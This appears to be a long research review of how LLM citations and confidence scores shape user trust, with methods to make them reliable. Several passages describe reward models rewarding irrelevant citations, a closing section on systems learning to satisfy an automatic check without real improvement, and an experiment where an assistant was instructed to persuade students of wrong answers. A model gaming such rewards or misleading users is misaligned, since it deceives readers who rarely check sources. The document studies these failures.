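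*SCOPE* (2026) measured a shift of this kind. Its method has an LLM judge compare two answers and withholds the verdict when the judge's confidence is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that at most 10% of the remaining verdicts would be wrong. When they set it on an easy benchmark and applied it to a harder one, up to 20% of the remaining verdicts were wrong. When they set it on the harder benchmark and applied it to the easy one, only 3.5–6.7% were wrong, so the method withheld more verdicts than necessary.

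A product may also behave differently from the model that was tested. Lee, like ffrench-Constant and colleagues, tested models through developer interfaces. A consumer chatbot adds its own instructions and often a web search, and either could change its accuracy and stated confidence.

Training a model to state better confidence figures doesn't remove the problem. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their real accuracy. On other subjects, it tracked how consistently they answered. A model trained this way could still state high confidence in an error it makes every time.

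## How do citations and confidence scores change what users believe and check?

Studies of how users respond to citations and confidence scores measure three things: stated trust (how far people say they believe an answer), preference (which of two answers they choose) and appropriate reliance (accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones). In the ferry example, a link to the Courier article might make readers surer that the Port Ellery ferry cut its winter crossings, and they might choose the linked answer over the same answer without a link. Stated trust and preference would both rise, although the article says only that the operator was considering the cut. Appropriate reliance is harder to measure, because researchers need answers they know to be right or wrong and must record what people do with them.

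### Links and stated trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, measured stated trust. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a GPT-4-based chatbot ten questions on any subject and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw either no citations, one per answer or five per answer. A citation was a number that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. For about half of those who saw citations, the addresses came from a Google search for pages related to the answer. The others saw addresses taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

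Answers without citations had an average rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five citations was small enough to be due to chance.

According to the abstract, the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". The supplementary results make the size of that effect easy to work out. Compared with no citations, valid ones raised trust by 0.394 points, and random ones scored 0.268 points below valid ones:

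gain from random citations = 0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points

The gain in trust from random links was about a third of the gain from valid citations. Ding and colleagues don't report a test of whether the gain from random links differs from zero. Judging by the group sizes, its margin of error is roughly 0.2 points, and the true margin is wider because the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent. Random links may therefore have raised trust slightly or not at all. More clearly, people trusted answers with irrelevant links less than answers with relevant ones, so at least some of them noticed a difference.

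But participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%). Ding and colleagues count this as checking, but it showed only the source's address, so participants probably read a source for even fewer answers. Of the participants who saw one citation per answer, 25% checked at least once, compared with 58% of those who saw five. The second group had more citations to point at, so they weren't necessarily more careful.

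Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. The abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when participants checked, but the study can't show whether the checking or the lower trust came first. Ding and colleagues theorize that people check what they already doubt. Seeing an irrelevant address had no detectable effect on how much participants trusted the chatbot's next few answers.

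### One bad link among good ones

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run in March and April 2024 with 4,927 participants chosen to resemble the adult population of the United States. Everyone read the same nine AI-generated answers, collected from Google, on subjects such as gun control, immigration and vaccines, and only the presentation differed between groups. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the five ratings to measure stated trust. Participants also said how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

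Adding links raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121 on a seven-point scale, which are small effects. In the main analysis, the probability of such a difference in trust arising by chance was below 0.1%, but that analysis treated each person's nine ratings as independent. A stricter test, which repeatedly reshuffled people between the groups, put the probability at 3%. The effect of links was larger among people without a college degree.

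To test false links, Li and Aral altered seven of the nine answers by replacing one link in each. The new link was broken in five answers and opened an irrelevant page in two. Each participant in the group with links saw three altered answers and four intact ones. Trust in the altered answers was 0.021 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and Aral conclude in the abstract that links raise trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated". But no group saw answers in which every link was false, so the design supports a narrower conclusion, that people didn't react to one bad link among good ones.

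The two answers that Li and Aral left out of this comparison had faults that Google itself had introduced. One was about government policies to fight inflation, but it included measures against deflation and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Participants who saw this answer with its links trusted it significantly more than those who saw it without them. In this case at least, the links raised trust in a partly wrong answer, even though participants could have found the error by checking the cited article.

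People shown links spent about six seconds longer on each page and made 0.33 more clicks. Even if every extra click went to a link, people would have opened one source for every three answers. The extra attention was greatest on the first three answers and then faded. Li and Aral also found that a bad link in the first answer had no significant effect on people's trust in the system.

### Do sources help people reject wrong answers?

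Neither experiment measured appropriate reliance, but Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues did in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In their experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, but participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

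This result is compatible with the finding that links raise trust. Suppose a hundred people read a wrong answer with a link. Ninety don't open the link but trust the answer slightly more because it is there, while ten open it and discover the error. Average trust could rise even though the link protected ten people from the error. How often a source helps depends on how many people open it and whether the page makes the error visible. People answering a factual question have more reason to open the source than people only rating how trustworthy an answer seems.

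### Which cited answers people prefer

The largest collection of data on citations measures which answers people prefer. Miroyan and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 votes that LMArena visitors cast between pairs of answers from March to May 2025. They found that people tended to prefer longer answers, answers with more citations, and answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media. Answers that cited Wikipedia tended to get fewer votes, perhaps because its articles are long and general or because the questions called for recent news.

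The researchers then had a language model read the pages cited in about 800 conversations and label each one as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, meaning that answers with more of them won more often. Irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient, 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Voters may have missed the irrelevant citations because some pages were on a related subject and some claims differed only subtly from the source, faults that can be found only by reading the page. But the votes don't establish that citations caused people's preferences. Answers with many citations may also cover more of the topic, and Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. Because citations might still influence votes, they turned citations off in a related test that compared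 a model with search to the same model without it.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern among experts. Its main dataset has 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two answers to a scientific question. Both answers had citations and drew on the same retrieved documents, and the researchers could look up the sources. A second dataset has 169 comparisons by annotators who had doctorates or were studying for them.

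Hou and colleagues separate the number of citations from their diversity, which they measure as entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer with eight citations has a diversity of 0 if they all go to one source and 2 if they are split evenly among four.

| An answer that has more of this than its rival, by one standard deviation | Change in chance of winning, 12,249 comparisons | Change in chance of winning, 169 comparisons |
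|---|---|---|
| Diversity of sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| Number of citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Mismatched citations | not measured | −10.1 points |

The experts preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations. They penalized mismatches, where a number in the text has no entry in the reference list or an entry has no number in the text. Anyone can see a mismatch without opening a source, so the penalty doesn't show that the experts detected unsupported claims.

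The two studies may conflict partly because they count citations differently. Miroyan and colleagues describe their measure as the number of cited sources, which is closer to source diversity than to a count of every citation, including repeats. Both groups of voters may have liked a wider range of sources, while the experts disliked seeing the same few cited repeatedly. The voters also differed. Researchers who know a field and can look up the papers are better able to notice that a citation adds nothing than members of the public asking about an unfamiliar topic.

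### How votes can reward the look of evidence

Votes like these matter beyond the websites that collect them, because developers use them to train reward models. Such a model gives each answer a score, r, and the difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that people will prefer one answer to the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. Miroyan and colleagues report coefficients from a model of this form, so the coefficients can be read as additions to the score. One more unit of supporting citations, on the study's normalized scale, would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57.2%, and one more unit of irrelevant citations would raise it to 56.7%.

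A reward model trained on such votes would learn to give nearly the same bonus for supporting citations and irrelevant ones. Finding a page that supports a claim can take several searches, while an irrelevant page on the same subject is easy to find. If both earn the same reward, training won't teach the language model to prefer the one that supports the claim. Voters rarely opening the links is enough to cause this, even if nobody wants misleading citations.

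None of these studies trained a model on the votes, so the size of the effect in real products is unknown. Companies can also add other rewards that depend on whether sources support the claims. But the mechanism is plausible because reward models pick up surface features, such as high stated confidence in Leng and colleagues' tests. Hou and colleagues point out that a model can learn to rely on a feature even if that feature didn't cause people's votes.

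Replacing the human voters with language models doesn't solve the problem. Hou and colleagues had four open models judge the same pairs of answers without access to the sources, and the models did not clearly penalize mismatched citations. The researchers then altered the reference list of one answer in each pair and left its text alone. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made the models choose that answer less often, by 6 to 20 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses so that the titles led to the wrong pages reduced its selection rate by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for only two of the four models. The models responded mainly to how the list looked, even though swapped addresses would be a worse fault than a wrong year for a reader who wants to check a claim.

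### Marking doubtful passages

Some products mark uncertain passages, either instead of giving sources or as well. Li and Aral showed a group of participants answers with coloured highlighting, modelled on a feature of Google's chatbot. Green marked statements for which a Google search had found similar content, and orange marked those for which it had found different content or nothing relevant. The paper's abstract describes the colours as the AI's confidence in its own conclusions, but participants were told that the colours reflected search results, and the researchers applied them by hand.

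Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points, more than links had raised it, and lowered willingness to share by 0.179. According to the abstract, this happened "whether that confidence is high or low". The experiment can't support that claim, because the highlighted answers had either both green and orange marks or only orange ones, never only green.

The published figures make it possible to estimate the effect of each version. Trust was 0.338 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If participants saw the two versions equally often, and x is the effect of the version with both colours, then:

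(x + x − 0.338) / 2 = −0.157, so x = 0.012

The version with both colours therefore hardly changed trust, and nearly all of the drop came from the version with only orange marks. This contradicts the claim in the paper's text that both versions reduced trust.

The drop in trust may have been reasonable, because the researchers had put the orange marks on claims for which they found conflicting evidence online. But participants rated whole answers, so it's unclear whether they doubted the marked sentences or everything on the page. They also spent five seconds less per page than people who saw no highlighting, perhaps because the colours saved them the effort of deciding what to doubt. This version had no links, so they couldn't open the source of a doubtful claim to check it.

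### Learning to correct a misleading score

Users may also learn from experience how reliable a product's confidence scores are. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people and a simulated AI. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. The AI then named the colour with the most dots and gave a confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the score was the only useful information. The task measures one part of appropriate reliance, the ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

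The AI was right half the time in every group, but its scores followed different rules.

| How the scores behaved | Correct judgements, first ten rounds | Correct judgements, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (above 50% usually right) | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident (above 75% usually right) | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident (above 25% usually right) | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (below 50% usually right) | 42% | 69% |

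People learned to correct for overconfident and underconfident scores about as well as they learned to use the ordinary ones. Reversed scores were much harder. Of the participants who saw them, 44% never got reliably above chance, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that converts the AI's stated confidence, c, into the accuracy that a participant expects, v:

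ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

The number b is the participant's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its scores. Both change a little after each round, in proportion to how wrong the participant's expectation was. At the start b was about 0.6, so people took a stated 50% to mean about 65%. By the end, those with the overconfident AI had a b of −1.9 and took the same 50% to mean about 13%. With reversed scores, the successful learners ended with a negative w, so they expected a higher score to mean a worse answer. The others ended with a w of almost zero, meaning they had stopped using the scores.

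The result is encouraging, but the task was unusually favourable. Anyone who knew the rule could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, which implies an AUROC close to 1, compared with 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence on trivia questions. Experience can teach users to believe an overconfident system only when its score reaches 75%, but it can't make up for scores that do a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones. Most users also don't learn within seconds whether an answer was right.

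### When better calibration changes nothing

If people can adjust to poor calibration, they may also fail to notice good calibration. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) used two small neural networks, neither of them a language model. One predicted rain and the other predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. In the rain experiment, 150 people saw 20 forecasts each and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan experiment, 175 people said how likely they would be to approve each of 20 loans. Participants learned the outcome after every decision and rated their trust in the system.

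Calibrating the forecasts reduced the average calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. It had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the forecasts or how closely their decisions followed them. This is not very surprising, because the original forecasts were already fairly good and nobody could detect an average error of nine points from 20 cases. The overconfidence measured in some language models is two or three times as large as that error, so the result may not apply to them.

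Another change did affect decisions. According to prospect theory, a theory from behavioural economics, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. A common formula for the probability that people act on is:

perceived probability = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues used γ = 0.71, a value from earlier research on Americans. At that value, people treat 90% as if it were about 79%. To correct for this, the system displayed a little over 90% when the calibrated chance was 79%, so that people would act as if it were 79%.

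With this correction, people's decisions followed the forecasts significantly more closely than with calibration alone in both experiments. Their stated trust didn't change, so asking only about trust would not have revealed the effect. Nizri and colleagues don't report whether people also made better decisions. The correction makes the displayed numbers wrong if users take them literally.

### Experts with two AI teammates

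The scores in the dots experiment came from a formula, but in *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed people using scores from real AI systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In two trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems. On some questions, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw suggestions from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Recording the answers before and after the suggestions lets the researchers measure reliance directly.

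In one question, the players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. They correctly said nitrogen. One AI teammate suggested carbon with 93% confidence, and the other suggested nitrogen with 87%. The players kept their answer, though following the higher score would have meant switching to the wrong one.

The example was typical. When people and AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers did little better than chance. The teams still did better than either the people or the AI systems alone, so they must have used other information. Explanations that referred to specific clues in the question made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But players were also swayed by quotations and by wording that resembled the question, although correct answers were associated with different features.

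The players failed to take a correct suggestion more often than they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one (3.9% of opportunities compared with 1.7%). They did worst when one AI teammate agreed with their mistake, failing to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. A second opinion that repeats a user's error can therefore do more harm than a badly calibrated confidence score.

The same experiment shows how one confident error can affect trust. Some questions let the AI teammates answer before the players could intervene, and teams could silence a teammate they distrusted. When a question had mentioned only a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one AI system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team silenced the system at once. But when Gor and colleagues calculated the best moment to silence each teammate, using knowledge that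 the players didn't have, they found that 73% of the decisions came too late.

### Persuasive text

Explanations can affect belief even when they carry no information about accuracy. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, asked people how likely a model's answers were to be right, then compared these estimates with the model's own confidence and with the correct answers. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated accuracy better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study measured stated trust, but it compared that trust with whether the answers were correct,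 so it comes closer to measuring appropriate reliance than a trust rating alone.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured what people did after an assistant tried to persuade them over a whole conversation. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant based on GPT-4.5. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. It displayed no confidence scores, so students could judge its reliability only from the conversations and, in some groups, from being told the right answer after each one.

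The third experiment, with 420 students, is the clearest test of reliance. For the first four questions, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Some students got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

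| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, told the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, not told | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, told the right answers | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, not told | 19% | 16% |

Students who learned the right answers became much more sceptical of the assistant that had misled them. Those who didn't learn them followed one assistant 38% of the time and the other 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Conversation was also far more persuasive than a bare hint (42% overall, compared with 17%).

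Feedback didn't stop every student from accepting wrong answers. The students who had seen the assistant get four questions right were the most likely to accept its error on the fifth. Their trust was reasonable given its record, but that record couldn't show whether the fifth answer was right. A confidence score that distinguished the fifth answer from the other four would have been useful, as would a source they could open.

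The conditions were artificial. The assistant was told to persuade and allowed to lie, and the students weren't allowed to look anything up. But people often ask a chatbot about things they can't judge for themselves and never learn whether it was right, much like the students in the groups without feedback.

The students' opinions of the assistant did not match how they acted. In an earlier experiment in the same series, 128 students got no feedback and ended with a question on which they had been unsure. They followed the assistant 90% of the time if it had been right four times before, and 89% of the time if it had been wrong four times. Yet in a survey afterwards, they rated the wrong assistant as making mistakes more often, with an average of 4.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.0 for the right one. A survey of trust alone would have made these users look more cautious than they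 were.

Jones and colleagues had expected students to detect the bad assistant without feedback, because people in older studies had managed something similar. In one of them, by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), people guessed the dates of historical events with the help of advisors who gave a best estimate and a range. A very wide range or a wildly wrong date could reveal that an advisor didn't know. The assistant in the new experiments gave no ranges and chose between only two answers, so its advice gave fewer such clues. It could also support a wrong answer with a fluent argument.

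## How can a system be built so that its citations and confidence scores hold up?

Users open few links and can rarely tell a well-founded percentage from an arbitrary one, so they will miss most of the errors that reach them. Developers can catch some errors before an answer appears, or train the model to make fewer. Each method deals with only one kind of error.

### Links that work

The simplest repair is to give the model a tool for testing its own links. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line tool called urlhealth, which requests an address and reports whether the page is live, dead but archived, or probably fabricated. It reports unclear results, such as a refusal or a timeout, as unknown. The model can then replace bad links and test the new ones, over several rounds. Three models answered 435 of the ExpertQA questions with the tool available.

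| Model | Non-working links without the tool | Non-working links with the tool | Links of unknown status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The rates below 1% exclude links of unknown status. Rao and colleagues used a real browser to open a sample of such links from their larger test, and 11% were dead. At that rate, another 1–2% of all the links here wouldn't work. The paper also lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably fabricated, three times the headline figure, perhaps because that count includes links the model later replaced.

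A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links didn't work, and 48 fabricated links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. Ordinary software could delete flagged links without relying on the model. A stricter design limits what the model can cite. The agent in *ATTRICITE* (2026) can return only a paper that it has retrieved and that the academic search engine Semantic Scholar lists, so it can't invent one.

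None of this makes a cited page more likely to support its sentence, because urlhealth never compares the two. A model can pass the test by replacing a dead link with any working page on the same subject. In the PwC group's tests, nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked, but fewer than half of its citations passed the fact check.

### Checking support before the answer appears

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks whether sources support its statements while it builds the answer. The language model first writes a draft with citations, using five retrieved passages. A separate model, trained to decide whether one text implies another, compares each statement with the passages it cites, and the system discards statements that fail. The language model then goes through the passages one at a time, decides whether each is useful and answers the question from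 that passage alone. The same checker tests these new statements, and the system labels those that pass with the passage they came from. Finally, the language model merges the statements that passed in both rounds into one answer and keeps the labels.

Qian and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. They used Llama 3 8B and 948 ambiguous factual questions. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high.

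| Version | Answer correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 41.6 | 81.1 | 74.6 | 77.7 |
| No support check | 41.6 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| No passage-by-passage selection | 38.6 | 79.4 | 71.8 | 75.4 |

The check improved the citations by almost nine points but didn't change the correctness of the answers. Choosing evidence before writing the final answer helped the answers more than the citations.

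Across five open models and four question sets, the full system scored 6 to 12 points higher on citation F1 than models simply asked to cite, but it still averaged only 50 to 59. On open-ended "how" and "why" questions, all five models' answers covered fewer of the expected points. On one question set that required combining several documents, citation F1 was between 21 and 39. Qian and colleagues suspect that the selection stage handles such questions badly, which makes sense because a model reading one passage at a time can't connect two. Research agents combine far more than five pages, and citation support tends to fall as they search more.

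Deleting the sentences that a checker rejects also removes supported ones when the checker is wrong. Leung and colleagues found that the AI judges they tested rejected 18–47% of the citations that did support their claims. Suppose 750 of a system's 1,000 cited sentences are supported, and its checker catches 90% of the unsupported ones but also rejects 30% of the supported ones. The system would display 525 supported sentences and 25 unsupported ones. The supported share would rise from 75% to 95%, but the system would also lose 225 supported sentences. A programming error can also make a checker reject supported claims. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) first reported that 34.1% of one system's cited claims lacked support, then corrected the analysis because its script had cut every passage to 1,500 characters before scoring.

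A system can also keep the sentence and correct its citation. Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *CiteFix*, examined answers from a product under development at Amazon. For one model, about 80% of the facts that readers couldn't verify from the cited source were in another document that the system had retrieved. Their program compares each cited statement with all the retrieved documents and replaces its citations with the same number of documents that match best. One fast version mostly counts shared words and usually takes about 0.015 seconds per statement. It raised the share of correctly cited facts by 13.6% relative to the original rate. Asking a second language model for the best source raised it by 7% and took about a hundred times as long.

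The same word-matching program made another model's citations worse, because that model was already citing well. The evaluation used only 50 questions, although people did the grading. The program also always supplies a source, so if the model makes up a fact, the program attaches whichever document most resembles it, which makes the error harder to notice.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

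*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods that cite during writing with four that cite afterwards, on four question sets and almost always with Llama 3.1 8B. Two annotators from a university library assessed 100 outputs for each combination of method and question set. The cited sources backed every claim in 78% of the outputs when citations were added afterwards and in 69% when they were written along with the text. The rate of citations that were fabricated or pointed to sources outside the reference collection was 37% for the methods that cite afterwards and 41% for those that cite during writing.

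These averages don't isolate the effect of timing, because two of the methods didn't run on every question set. A fairer comparison uses only the basic retrieval method in each group. Coverage here is the share of expected sources that appear in the answer.

| Question set | Precision, citing while writing | Precision, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
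|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 42% | 44% | 34% | 62% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16% | 10% | 58% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 27% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 78% | 72% | 70% | 75% |

Adding citations after writing gave higher coverage on all four datasets, and citing while writing was clearly more precise on two. Saxena and colleagues define recall in nearly the same words as coverage but report much lower values for it. On ALCE, adding citations afterwards scored 28% for recall and 62% for coverage, so the coverage figures should be treated with some caution.

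Retrieval usually made a bigger difference than the timing of citations. On the fact-checking set, it raised the combined score for precision and recall from 27% to 77% when the model cited while writing. The one exception was ALCE, where a method without retrieval scored 88%, higher than every method with it. This looks more like a quirk of the test than a reason to do without sources.

Adding citations after the text is written also can't show what the model used to write it. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) tries to recover this by having a model list the steps, such as paraphrasing or merging, that turn source sentences into the finished text. When the method reconstructed these steps for an existing text, its citations scored an F1 of 47.4, compared with 7.8 for the next-best method. However, a reconstruction only shows how the text could have come from those sentences.

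### Rewarding citations in training

In Khan and Bhuyan's test, rewarding search agents for correct final answers didn't make them cite more faithfully, so some developers reward the citations themselves. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses a citation reward with two parts. The first is the share of cited identifiers that match a retrieved passage. For the second, an LLM judge reads each claim with all the passages it cites and gives 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The judge also gives a point if the passages are relevant, and the system combines the support and relevance scores into an F1. Because the judge sees all of a claim's passages together, an irrelevant citation next to a good one may not lower the score.

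*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a reward of the same form:

citation reward = 0.6 × F1 + 0.4 × format score

If the format score again measures whether identifiers match, an answer whose citations all lead to real passages but support nothing still earns 0.4.

Training can produce large measured gains. According to Rao and colleagues, CaLF, a method that trains a model with feedback from a support checker, raised citation F1 by 34 points over prompting with examples. Another method, AGREE, raised citation recall by 16 to 37 points. But both worked with fixed collections of documents, where every source exists. Training also doesn't always help. When Qian and colleagues tested APO, which trains models to prefer better-cited sentences, its citation F1 was 4 to 16 points below that of plain prompting for all five models, though they were comparing APO with their own system.

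The published tests for some newer agents don't show whether their sources support their claims any better. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards citations in training, but its test on long reports scores comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. A report could score higher on all four even if its sources supported fewer of its claims.

### Recalibrating a score

The easiest way to fix confidence scores is to adjust the displayed number without changing the model. The developer collects questions that have known answers and resemble those users ask, and keeps them out of the system's training. The developer then uses some of these questions to measure how often answers at each stated confidence are correct, adjusts the displayed scores to match, and tests the adjustment on the remaining questions.

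Suppose the ferry chatbot gives 95% confidence on 400 such questions. Of the first 200 answers, 160 are right, so the developer displays 80% whenever the model gives 95%. Of the other 200, 156 are right, or 78%, so the new label is 2 points too high, while the old one would have been 17 points too high. Chance alone typically shifts a share like this by about 3 points even with 200 answers, so every confidence level needs many graded answers.

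Now suppose the model also stated 90% on 100 questions and got 82 right. A simple lookup table would display 82% for a stated 90% and 80% for a stated 95%. This reverses the order because of a difference that could easily be due to chance. A common solution is to merge the two groups and display 242/300, or 81%, for both.

Recalibration doesn't improve discrimination. For GPT-5.6 Sol on Sánchez's clean documents, it would replace a near-constant confidence score of 98% with one of 83%, which would be accurate on average but wouldn't help anyone find the errors.

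### Training a model to state better probabilities

Training can change the score itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave a model one point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier penalty for its stated confidence, q:

- reward for a right answer = 1 − (1 − q)²
- reward for a wrong answer = −q²

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining two paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of those paragraphs, so that low confidence was often justified. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets.

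| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other question sets | AUROC, other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a second model trained to predict errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward that includes the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

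The penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one point. When the model trained only on right answers was told to analyse its own uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The advantage was smaller on mathematics, where the new reward and the second model both reached an ECE of 0.10 and the second model ranked answers better.

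In April 2026, Guo, Gu and colleagues reported similar results in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, using a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is the same reward written differently, since 2q − q² equals 1 − (1 − q)². Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that always stated 35.8% confidence would score 0.230, so the training did more than lower every confidence score.

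The share of errors that were strongly overconfident (stated confidence above 70%) fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The exact meaning of these percentages is unclear because the paper describes two ways of sorting errors, one by stated confidence and one by an LLM judge that does not use it.

Training can also make a model's hedging words better match how consistent its answers are. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question ten times and added a phrase that matched how well the answers agreed, such as "likely" for 55–70%. They then trained the model on the results. OLMo 2 13B's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship between wording and agreement and 1 means a perfect match. The untrained model scored only 0.58 when asked to express its uncertainty. Training lowered accuracy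 by 0.5 to 3.6 points. Because the phrases are based on agreement between answers, a model that repeats the same mistake every time is trained to label it "certain".

### Answering less often

A system can use a confidence score to withhold doubtful answers. This lowers the error rate but also withholds some right answers. The trade-off depends on discrimination, which is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is poor for the travel chatbot from the calibration example, whose AUROC over 100 questions was 0.59, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

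| Answers shown | Number shown | Wrong | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 26 | 26% | 0 |
| Stated confidence of at least 80% | 80 | 19 | 24% | 13 |
| Stated confidence of 95% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 34 |

Withholding half the answers removes 16 errors but also 34 right answers. A score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one could remove all 26 errors without losing any right answers. With GPT-5.6 Sol on Sánchez's clean documents, a 90% threshold would have withheld nothing, because every answer scored at least 90%.

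The best threshold depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and no answer counts as 0, the system should answer when its probability of being right, p, satisfies:

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If an error does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold for answering is 80%. If errors carry no penalty, as in tests that count only right answers, the system should always guess. The formula works only with real probabilities, so the developer has to recalibrate the score first.

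A system can look for more evidence instead of withholding an answer. Guo and colleagues trained a second version of their model to write a marker in its reasoning whenever its confidence in a fact was low. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If p is the chance of being right, using the marker gives a higher expected score when 3.5p is greater than 5p − 2(1 − p), which means when p is below 57%.

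In one test, a system that used the marker to trigger a new search caught 88% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 15% before training. Across six question sets, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose less, from 38% to 59%. Accuracy on those sets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain may come from formatting, because the model gave a final answer in the required form only 59% of the time before training and almost always did afterwards.

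### Learning to satisfy the check

A system trained against an automatic check may learn to pass the check without getting better at what the check is meant to measure. *DEEPRUBRIC* tells its judge to rate a statement "fully supported" if the source backs most of its information. The Courier article matches the chatbot's sentence on the ferry, the winter crossings and the 40% figure, and differs only in saying that the operator was still considering the cut. A judge following that instruction could rate the sentence "fully supported", and training would then reward the error that misleads the reader.

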